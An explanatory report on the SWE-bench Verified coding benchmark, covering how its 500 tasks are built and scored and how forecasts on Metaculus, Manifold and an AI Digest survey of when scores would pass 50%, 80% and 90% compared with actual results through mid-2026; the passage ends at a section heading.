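# Forecasting when AI would pass 50%, 80% and 90% on SWE-bench Verified

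## What SWE-bench Verified measures and how a score is produced

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers use to test how well their systems repair existing software. Each task is a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and that a human programmer later fixed. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 with the researchers behind SWE-bench, the benchmark it was drawn from, and it became a prominent measure of AI coding ability. It was also convenient to forecast because the result is a single percentage. People predicted when the best score would pass 50%, 80% or 90%, or what it would be at the end of 2025, on the forecasting site Metaculus, on the play-money market Manifold and in surveys. By June 2026 AI systems had passed all three levels.

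### One task from start to finish

Django, a framework for building websites, includes code that checks whether a new username is acceptable. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that this check accepted names ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. The check compares each name with a pattern that ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of a text or the position just before a final newline. Grosse proposed new symbols for both ends of the pattern. The programmers who handled the report found that the opening symbol already worked and changed only the closing one, to `\Z`. Debian's *validators.py*, a copy of the file from a later Django release, has the new ending. The programmers' change is the task's gold patch, the human-written reference solution.

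To turn the episode into a test, SWE-bench gives the AI system the text of the report and the whole repository (the project's code files) as it stood before the fix. The system must produce its own patch, a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing the gold patch or the tests. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes one system's run on this task, labelled django-11099. The system found the right file, tried to reproduce the fault, edited two lines and checked the result.

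Two groups of hidden tests then determine whether the patch solves the task. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. For the Django task, such a test checks that the code rejects a name ending in a newline. Tests in the second group passed before the gold patch and still passed after it, so they can catch a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks something else. In the original benchmark, the median task had one test in the first group and 51 in the second, according to the paper that introduced it, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

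The grading software restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the software tries to repair its formatting, and if that also fails, the task scores zero. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. According to the SWE-bench documentation, the current version prepares a separate Docker image for each task. The image is a sealed copy of the software environment that the old code needs.

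There is no partial credit. A patch that fixes the reported fault but breaks one older test earns exactly as much as an empty file. The score, which the official leaderboard of SWE-bench lists as "% Resolved", is therefore a plain count turned into a percentage:

score = 100 × (tasks resolved ÷ 500)

Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so passing 50% means resolving more than 250 tasks, passing 80% more than 400, and passing 90% more than 450.

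Some scores are based on fewer than 500 tasks, because testers drop tasks that need network access or old software packages that no longer install cleanly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where that research group publishes its own runs, uses 484 tasks. According to the page, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though later Anthropic releases used the full set. The omissions seem to matter little. Without Epoch's 16 excluded tasks, GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. Dropping those tasks could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16.

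### Why the original benchmark understated ability

Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench almost entirely by automatic filtering. They collected about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded those where no test went from failing to passing, or where the code would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. The best model in their main experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them.

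Some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether this was intended. The maintainers decided to retire the setting and show a warning to anyone who used it. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, and the wording appeared only in a discussion that the AI system never sees, so a system that made the setting work perfectly would still fail.

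Besides over-specific tests of this sort, OpenAI found vague issue descriptions and environments that were hard to set up reliably, which made tests fail regardless of the patch. All three faults lower scores by causing good answers to fail.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

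By that arithmetic, about 540 tasks survived. OpenAI included as many as possible of those that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, and chose the rest of the 500 at random from the remaining tasks. In a typical approved task, from the algebra program SymPy, the bug report includes a short expression that makes a function crash, and the hidden test checks that the same expression now gives the right answer. OpenAI admitted that the filter probably discarded some sound tasks. Later checks also found faulty tests in many of the tasks that remained.

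The best score in the launch post was 33.2%, or 166 tasks, by OpenAI's GPT-4o with the open-source program Agentless. The same combination had scored 16% on the original benchmark.

The score doubled partly because the broken tasks were gone and partly because the new set was easier. Reviewers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, against more than 90% in the new set. But OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which a shift towards easier tasks alone would not produce. The rise was clearest in the two easiest difficulty bands, which hold most of the tasks. The evidence for harder tasks is thin.

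### What the 500 tasks contain

In June 2025 Epoch AI published a close look at the contents. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, concluded that the benchmark mostly tests simple bug fixes in familiar code. The "simple" rests largely on the reviewers' time estimates, which assume an experienced engineer who already knows the project:

| Estimated time for a human | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
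|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

These times are probably too short. Brand and Denain cite a trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the under-15-minutes group. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. The line counts and an Amazon analysis, also cited by Brand and Denain, are firmer evidence that most of the fixes are small. Amazon classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisation of existing code.

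The way tasks were selected explains much of this. Pull requests that resolve one reported issue and include a test tend to be small and self-contained. Human reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions, although unclear requests are a large part of what working programmers deal with.

Most of the tasks use code from a few well-known projects. Django alone supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, up from 37% of the original benchmark. Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn together account for more than 80%, while the five smallest projects share about 8%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The code is public and widely copied, so it was very likely in models' training data, and a company's private code may well be harder for them. Forecasting scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore largely means forecasting how well models make small repairs to these five projects.

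Brand and Denain also estimated how many tasks were still defective. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 to be invalid. Applied to all 85 tasks, that rate implies that about 6% of the benchmark is broken. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raises the estimate to about 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10% and described their judgements as deliberately strict. At the upper end of that range, a system would have hardly any room to score above 90%.

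### Scaffolds and attempts

A language model only produces text, so to work on a repository it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and submit a change. Anthropic built a deliberately minimal scaffold for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The scaffold carries out each action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats until the model submits. In the run that Anthropic described as typical, the model looked through the repository, wrote a short script that reproduced the fault, changed the source code and ran the script again. It submitted after 12 steps, while some other runs took more than 100.

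Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than switching to a new model. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with Agentless in DeepSeek's own test. Developers also tune their models to particular scaffolds, so a model can score poorly with unfamiliar tools even if it is good at fixing bugs. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

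Scores also differ in how many attempts the system makes at each task. For a single-attempt score, the system works through each task once and submits the result. Other systems produce several patches and choose one to submit, which can raise the score substantially. If a model solves a given task 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Real attempts are less independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the system still has to pick a correct patch without seeing the hidden tests.

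That choice can easily go wrong. In experiments on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, *$V_1$* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches per task and then judge them. One task concerned an error message that gave the wrong format for time durations. When the model graded each patch separately, it chose one that added a help text but left the faulty message unchanged. When it compared patches in pairs, it chose one that corrected the message and passed. On other tasks, grading patches separately worked better.

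Brand and Denain advise watching the single-attempt score, because it is closer to what users of coding assistants experience. But the full SWE-bench leaderboard mixes all kinds of systems, from simple loops to elaborate setups with many attempts and a review stage. A separate "bash only" view shows every model run in the same bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. "The best score on SWE-bench Verified" can therefore refer to several different numbers on the same day.

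### How to read the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. On a date question, they predict when something will happen, such as a score first passing 80%. On a numeric question, they predict a quantity, such as the best score on the last day of a year. For both kinds, according to Metaculus's guide, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible answers. The site combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and displays it with its 25th and 75th percentiles. If a date question has a median of 1 March and a middle half (the range between those two percentiles) from November to September, the forecasters as a group see a 50% chance that the event comes before 1 March, a 25% chance that it comes before November and a 25% chance that it comes after September.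 Even a well-calibrated group should see half of all outcomes fall outside the middle half, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. The site's administrators resolve, or officially settle, each question using its written criteria, and can annul it if one of its key assumptions fails.

Manifold users buy and sell shares in an outcome with mana, a play money they cannot convert to cash, and the market's price serves as the probability. A market's creator can decide how it resolves.

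## The forecasting questions and what counted as passing a level

Of the three levels, only 90% seems to have had its own date question on Metaculus, *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). The closest question for the other two is *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), which opened three days after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified. Its title at first named only SWE-bench, and an edit later added "Verified version", so the earliest forecasters may have been forecasting the original, harder benchmark.

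Two more Metaculus questions asked what the best score would be at the end of 2025. They bear on the 80% level indirectly, since a median forecast of exactly 80% means even odds that scores will have passed 80% by then. The first, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?*, came from a larger survey by the publisher AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents to the survey, though every question was optional. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team posted the second question (Metaculus, 2025) under the same title.

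| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: date of 75% | 16 August 2024 | 9 | open in February 2025 |
| Metaculus: date of 90% | 27 September 2024 | 13, later 15 | open in September 2025 |
| Metaculus: date of 97.5% | 27 September 2024 | 1 | annulled on 12 November 2024 |
| Metaculus: best score by end of 2025 (survey's version) | by December 2024 | 5 in December 2024 | no outcome posted by June 2026 |
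| Metaculus: best score by end of 2025 (Harvard group's version) | 9 February 2025 | 10 | closed on 17 February 2025, outcome pending |
| Metaculus: best score on the original SWE-bench before 2025 | 24 March 2024 | 25 | resolved at 29.4% |
| AI Digest survey: best score by end of 2025 | 30 November 2024 | up to 421 | 80.9% |

AI systems have since passed both 75% and 90%, so the two date questions now have answers, whether or not Metaculus has recorded them.

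The annulled question, *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), lasted less than seven weeks. It was probably annulled because it was set up incorrectly. The title calls for a date, but the page shows a "49% chance", which is how a yes/no question is answered.

The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* used the survey question and attracted 51 traders. A second version of the market, with 15 traders, offered cash prizes. When Manifold shut down its cash programme in February 2025, it settled this version more than ten months early by splitting the payout across all possible answers. Shares in the correct range, 75% to 85%, paid 24% of their full value, and shares in each of the two higher ranges paid 29%.

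### Which benchmark, and whose score

The choice of benchmark mattered in Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench in 2024?* Its creator asked the 16 traders whether to switch the market to SWE-bench Verified, because faulty tasks kept the highest attainable score on the original SWE-bench below 100%. The market would stay with the original only if a majority opposed the change.

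The market resolved NO, which was correct only for the original SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% in October 2024, and by the end of December the best score had passed the 50% line and reached about 62.2%, according to the background notes to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*. For the original, Metaculus's *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark before 2025?* (2024) resolved at 29.4%, where "unassisted" means that nobody tells the system which files to edit.

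The one market that covers all three levels, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, also uses the original benchmark rather than SWE-bench Verified. So does a Manifold market on whether OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4 would pass 50%.

The questions used the same benchmark but took the score from different sources. Manifold's copy of the survey question uses the figure AI Digest reports. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the survey's resolution decisions and therefore stayed anonymous on its leaderboard of forecasters, as he explained in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The market on the top score in 2025 accepts official announcements from companies, laboratories and academic institutions. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* used only the press releases of listed laboratories, and resolved to Anthropic. Manifold's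 *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* has the loosest rule, accepting a paper, a leaderboard entry or "another credible source".

These differences can decide whether a system has passed a level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the survey's final figure as 80.9%, which matches Anthropic's own result for Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison reported in early 2026 that the same model scored 76.8% in the SWE-bench team's bash-only comparison, a difference of about 20 tasks. Opus 4.5 led that comparison, so a question based on it would still have had no score above 80%, months after Anthropic's announcement had settled questions that accepted developers' own results.

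Scores can also change after a model is first tested. For example, the default chart on Epoch AI's page now shows only results from after the February 2026 upgrade, which raised Epoch's measured scores. An older model can therefore appear above a level it missed in Epoch's first test, and anyone reading a crossing date from the chart has to choose between the model's release date and the date of the new run. The survey largely avoided this problem because its question was about the best performance "as of December 31st 2025". For Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?*, the creator ruled that a score on a renamed or "significantly updated" benchmark would not count, but did not say how large an update would be significant.

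### How extra attempts moved the 80% date

The survey's rules, which Manifold's copy sets out in full, allow any scaffold or tool as long as the system has no systematic unfair advantage over human programmers and its computing costs no more than a human's wages for the same work. For example, if a programmer earning $100 an hour would need half an hour for a fix, the system's computing for that fix can cost up to $50.

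The rules exclude pass@k, in which a system writes *k* patches, software grades them all with the hidden tests, and the best one counts. Human programmers have no such tests when they fix a bug. Binksmith and colleagues therefore rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 before its release, which they described as the best of five attempts. They put the valid record in May 2025 at 70%.

The organisers would not have accepted 71.7% as an answer, but the figure still influenced the survey. Epoch AI lists it as the score at the time of forecasting for people who answered after the o3 announcement, and some respondents extrapolated from 72%.

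Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, are a harder case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives two scores for each model:

| Model | Standard run | With parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

For the higher scores, Anthropic had the model write several patches for each task and discarded those that broke tests already visible in the repository. A separate scoring model then picked one of the remaining patches without using the hidden tests. Sonnet 4's score of 80.2% equals 401 tasks, one more than needed to reach 80%, while Opus 4 fell three tasks short of 80%.

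The best single-attempt score was still well below 80%. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, reached nearly 75%, which the trade publication R&D World called the highest score in a standard configuration. The first single-attempt score above 80% came in November 2025, from Opus 4.5. Counting parallel attempts moves the date of passing 80% six months earlier.

Whether Sonnet 4's score should have counted depends on how one reads the survey's rules. The survey's reason for excluding pass@k does not apply, because Anthropic selected among attempts without using the hidden tests. But Binksmith and colleagues had written two weeks earlier that they accepted only the "best of 1 attempt". The limit on computing costs doesn't settle the matter either, since Anthropic gave neither the number of attempts nor their price. In the newsletter Interconnects, *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called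 the presentation arguably misleading, because the higher scores came from a version that users could not access.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasters' own organisation, used the stricter, single-attempt standard in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the AI 2027 scenario's prediction of 85% by mid-2025 with Opus 4.1's 74.5%, a miss of 10.5 points. Against Sonnet 4's 80.2%, the miss would have been 4.8 points. The scenario's starting point of 72% appears to be o3's rejected multiple-attempt score. If so, the grading compared a multiple-attempt score with a later single-attempt one, which made progress look slower than it was.

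Other markets would probably have treated Sonnet 4 differently. The market on the year of 95% allows unlimited computing, so parallel attempts seem acceptable there. The market on the top score in 2025 bars an "ensemble of different approaches", but several attempts by one model are not obviously an ensemble. The SWE-bench leaderboard accepts systems that write and review several patches. This is consistent with Manifold's copy of the survey rules, which says the leaderboard takes only pass@1 submissions, because a system may draft many patches internally as long as it submits one.

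### Missing tasks and contaminated scores

None of the markets' rules mention scores based on fewer than 500 tasks, although one trader on Manifold's copy of the survey question complained about OpenAI's use of 477. This gap in the rules matters most when a score falls just short of a level, as GPT-5's 74.9% did in August 2025. That score is about 357 of the 477 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been 71.4%, and if it had solved them all, 76%. It would have needed to solve 18 of them to reach 75%. Epoch AI's comparison for GPT-5 Mini suggests that leaving out these tasks usually changes a score very little, but GPT-5 was only a tenth of a point short of 75%.

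A rule that counted only results on the full set of 500 tasks would have removed the doubt about whether partial runs qualified. The market on the top score comes closest, since it requires "standard SWE-Bench Verified methodology", but it is unclear whether that means running the full set.

The survey's rules go further than the others on contamination. The organisers must adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that training on the benchmark's tasks or solutions substantially raised it. The rules don't specify how to calculate the adjustment. The organisers would need to estimate how many tasks a model would have solved without having seen the answers, and outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported evidence of contamination in February 2026, after the organisers had settled on 80.9%. The rules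 don't specify whether evidence that emerges after a result is settled should reopen it.

### What a median from nine people is worth

Only 9 people forecast when AI would pass 75%, and 15 forecast when it would pass 90%. With groups this small, the median depends heavily on who happened to take part.

Assume the nine forecasters were a random sample of a much larger population of similar forecasters, and that each gave one date independently. The range from their second-earliest to their second-latest date would then have about a 95% chance of including the larger population's median. With 15 forecasters, the range needed for that confidence would run from the fourth-earliest to the fourth-latest date. With 421, it would cover only about the middle tenth of the dates.

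Neither the Metaculus forecasters nor the 421 survey respondents were a random sample. Metaculus forecasters can see the community prediction, so they may copy one another. Any copying, together with the extra weight on recent forecasts, makes the effective number of independent opinions smaller than the number of forecasters. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest recruited the survey respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't correct for a shared outlook.

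Small groups can give very different forecasts, as they did on the two Metaculus questions about the best score at the end of 2025. Five people answered the survey's version in December 2024, with a median of 79.8, and ten answered the Harvard group's version in February 2025, with a median of 94.2. New information may explain some of the gap, but the best score had risen by only a few points between those dates.

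Forecasts also go stale unless people return to update them. In February 2025, the community prediction for 75% still had 7.8% of its probability on dates before 14 August 2024. Those dates could be right only if a system had scored above 75% by the day after the benchmark's release, when the best published score was 33.2%. The prediction's 25th percentile was 23 February 2025, so nearly a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed without a score of 75%. Removing those dates and scaling up the rest would have moved the median from July 2025 to several months later.

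Manifold's market on the original SWE-bench also shows signs of inattention. At one point its prices implied a 95% chance that AI would reach 50% by 2028 and a 97% chance that it would reach 60%. Any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. A trader could have profited by correcting the prices, but the market had only 26 traders and none had yet done so.

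## How the forecasts compared with the scores

### The record from 33% to 96%

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 96.0% in just under two years:

| Date | System | Score | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | best score at launch |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | Anthropic's minimal scaffold |
| December 2024 | top of the SWE-bench leaderboard | 54.2%, then 62.2% | above 50% by the start of the month |
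| December 2024 | o3, before its release | 71.7% | several attempts |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% with parallel attempts |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 tasks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | first single-attempt score above 75% from a major developer |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | first single-attempt score above 80% |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | access for selected partners only |
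| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 95.0% and 95.5% | averages of five runs |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | highest published score |

The leaderboard figures come from a trader's comment on Manifold's copy of the survey question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic published the scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) reports the score for Opus 5. That record may never be broken, because developers are abandoning the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results for three related benchmarks but not for SWE-bench Verified.

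Scores rose fastest in the first months, and much of that rise came from better scaffolds. The 62.2% entry ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 49% in Anthropic's own, simpler scaffold. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored about 33% in an even simpler one. The scores of this one model therefore span most of the gap between the record at launch and the record at the end of 2024.

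Then progress slowed. In the six and a half months from GPT-5's release to late February 2026, the record rose by six points, all of them by the end of November. Two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, fell just short of Opus 4.5. On 23 February OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the benchmark.

Six weeks later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a jump of 13 points. The number of unsolved tasks fell from about 95 to about 30.

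Among models that anyone could use, the record rose less abruptly, though still quickly, in several steps during the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company withheld the model from general release, largely because of its hacking abilities, and offered it to partners for defensive security work. The next step among generally available models was Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% on 16 April, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Opus 4.8 followed with 88.6%, and Fable 5 with 95.0% in June.

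### When scores would pass 75% and 90%

Metaculus forecasters expected both levels too early, at least if only single-attempt scores count:

| Level | Forecast read in | Median date | Date passed | Days after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | February 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 62 |
| 90% | about February 2025 | 21 September 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 198 |
| 90% | September 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 90 |

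The first forecast for 90% came from 13 people on Metaculus, and its middle half ran from 28 March 2025 to 24 July 2026. The actual date fell within that range, more than three months before its end. If the question required a generally available model, the date would be 9 June 2026, when Anthropic published Fable 5's score. That is 261 days after the first forecast's median and 153 days after the second's, but still within the first forecast's middle half.

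By September 2025 the error had fallen from 198 days to 90. Much of that drop came from forecasting closer to the event. In both February and September, the forecasters expected 90% to arrive in a little over half the time it took. The February median implied a wait of about seven months, and the actual wait was about fourteen. The September median implied about four months, and the actual wait was about seven.

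Nine forecasters on Metaculus predicted when AI would pass 75%, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 23 February 2025 to 28 September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75% two months after their median date, so they were too optimistic if only single attempts count. If parallel attempts also count, they were too pessimistic, because Claude Sonnet 4 passed 75% on 22 May 2025, 68 days before the median.

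Removing the probability assigned to dates already past would move the group's median to the original 62.5th percentile. A straight line between the published median and the 75th percentile puts that point in late February 2026. The true point was probably somewhat earlier, because forecasters usually give distant dates less weight. Even the single-attempt record came sooner than this corrected median.

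The two forecasts also contradicted each other. Forecasters on the first question gave a 25% chance that scores would not pass 75% until after 28 September 2026, while those on the second gave a 25% chance that scores would not pass 90% until after 24 July 2026. Any score above 90% is also above 75%, so the date for 90% should not have been the earlier one. Different people answered each question, and nobody had to reconcile the answers.

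### The best score at the end of 2025

Several groups forecast the best score as of 31 December 2025, which AI Digest settled at 80.9%:

| Forecasters | Forecast read in | Median | Middle half | Median minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, survey's version (5 people) | December 2024 | 79.8 | 74.5 to 85.4 | −1.1 |
| AI Digest survey (up to 421) | from November 2024 | 88 | not given | +7.1 |
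| Metaculus, Harvard group's version (10) | February 2025 | 94.2 | 90.5 to 96.9 | +13.3 |
| Manifold (51 traders by the close) | October 2025 | about 83 | not given | about +2 |

The five people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* a year in advance came within six tasks of the outcome. The last forecast on Metaculus, 81.8, was closer, but it is undated. Forecasters may have settled on it after Anthropic published Opus 4.5's score, when making an accurate forecast would have required little foresight.

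The Harvard student group's forecast on Metaculus was the furthest from the outcome, and it was very confident for a forecast made so far from the deadline. The outcome fell almost ten points below the forecast's 25th percentile. A guess that the record would stay at o3's 71.7% all year would have been closer, missing by 9.2 points. Fable 5 passed the level the students forecast, 94.2%, in June 2026, a little over five months after the deadline.

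Manifold's traders bet on ranges of scores. In late October 2025 their prices implied a 59% chance of the correct range, 75% to 85%, a 31% chance of 85% to 90%, and a 5% chance of anything higher. If the 59% probability is spread evenly across its range, the market's median is about 83%. In February, Manifold had settled the cash version of the market with the correct range at 24%. The traders in October had a much easier task than the survey respondents because only about two months remained and Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2%.

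### Why the survey overshot

Epoch AI looked through the explanations that some respondents gave in the survey, the largest of these forecasts. Those who expected high scores made three main arguments. First, fixing bugs suits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Second, AI companies train specifically for this benchmark, which Anthropic often puts first in its announcements, and have staff whose job is to raise the score. Third, benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. Respondents who placed the current score at 72% thought it was on the steep part and would reach about 90% within the year.

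The survey initially gave a reference score of 55.0%, from Amazon's Q Developer Agent. Several weeks after the survey opened, and after OpenAI announced o3, the organisers raised the reference to o3's score of 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts started from the old figure. This makes the 88% median hard to interpret, because it implies a rise of 33 points from the first baseline but only about 16 from the second. The actual rise was 25.9 points from the first baseline, or 78% of what the median implied, and 9.2 points from the second, or 56%.

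The new baseline may have raised the forecasts, because respondents who extrapolated from o3's disallowed score started too high for the question they were answering. The lateness of the update can't explain the overshoot, since the old baseline would have led to lower forecasts.

Epoch AI thought the respondents' arguments were broadly correct and was slightly puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that the benchmark had enough faulty tasks to keep scores near 80%. In its own tests, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, so the median respondent was predicting that a single system would solve slightly more tasks than all of those models combined. Epoch suggested that models might still be failing some solvable tasks, or that the shortfall might be due to chance. It advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the shortfall.

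The 2026 scores support that advice. The record passed 88% on 7 April, 97 days after the deadline, so the survey median was about seven points too high or about three months too early. Because the record can stay flat for four months and then jump by 13 points, a small error in timing can look like a large error in the score.

The survey covered five benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified was the only one on which the median forecast was too high. The median was too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62% against an outcome of 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use (60% against 72.6%). The medians for the other two, in mathematics and machine-learning research, were very close to the outcomes. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant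 difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### A forecast from release dates

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores of early 2026 with a statistical model instead of a poll. They used little more than the release dates of AI models. Their method predicts an Elo rating from the release date, then a benchmark score from the Elo rating.

Elo ratings come from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two language models and choose the one they prefer, and the ratings summarise the results. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of such comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues first took the models that had the highest rating of any released so far and fitted a straight line through their ratings:

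Elo = *a* × release date + *b*

They then fitted an S-curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−(*c* × Elo + *d*))

The data determine the four constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The forecast for January 2026 comes from putting that date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second. The S-curve keeps the forecast score below 100%, and each additional Elo point adds less to the forecast score as it nears that limit.

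The researchers chose this method after testing six on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models of their time, the method based on Elo ratings had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method based on a combined score from many benchmarks had a slightly smaller error, 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model. The six benchmarks in this test covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. None required a model to work through a repository, so the error on SWE-bench Verified could have been larger.

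The researchers' two forecasts for January 2026 used results from different scaffolds. The lower forecast, 54%, used only the results of 17 models in the researchers' own simple scaffold, which allowed 50 messages per task. The higher forecast, 87%, also used the best public results, many from elaborate scaffolds built for this benchmark.

The higher forecast was 6.1 points above the actual record. That was well within the typical error of the backtests and slightly closer to the record than the survey median was. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer on each task. Developers did use those gains, but the forecast was still too high.

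The lower forecast did much worse. The nearest later equivalent is the SWE-bench team's bash-only comparison, in which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in early 2026, almost 23 points above the forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differ and Opus 4.5 can reason at length, which the lower forecast deliberately left out. Still, the method did not account for how much less models would come to depend on their scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 29 points less in the simple scaffold than in the best public one, and the two forecasts implied a similar gap of 33 points a year later. For Opus 4.5, the gap between the bash-only score and Anthropic's own result was about four points.

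### AI 2027's 85%

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the most aggressive forecast. It predicted in a footnote that coding agents would score 85% by the middle of that year.

The scenario's prediction of 85% by mid-2025 was wrong however attempts are counted. The best single-attempt score by then was 72.7%, and Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% with parallel attempts. OpenAI's codex-1 scored 83.9% when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed the hidden tests. The record passed 85% in April 2026, nine months late and a year after the scenario was published.

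In its own grading, the AI Futures Project used a starting score of 72% and Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%. By those figures, scores had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19% of the expected progress. Starting from 70%, the record that AI Digest accepted in May 2025, they had risen by 4.5 of 15 points, or 30%. The forecast was far too fast from either baseline, but the size of the error depends heavily on which one is used.

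### What so few questions can show about skill

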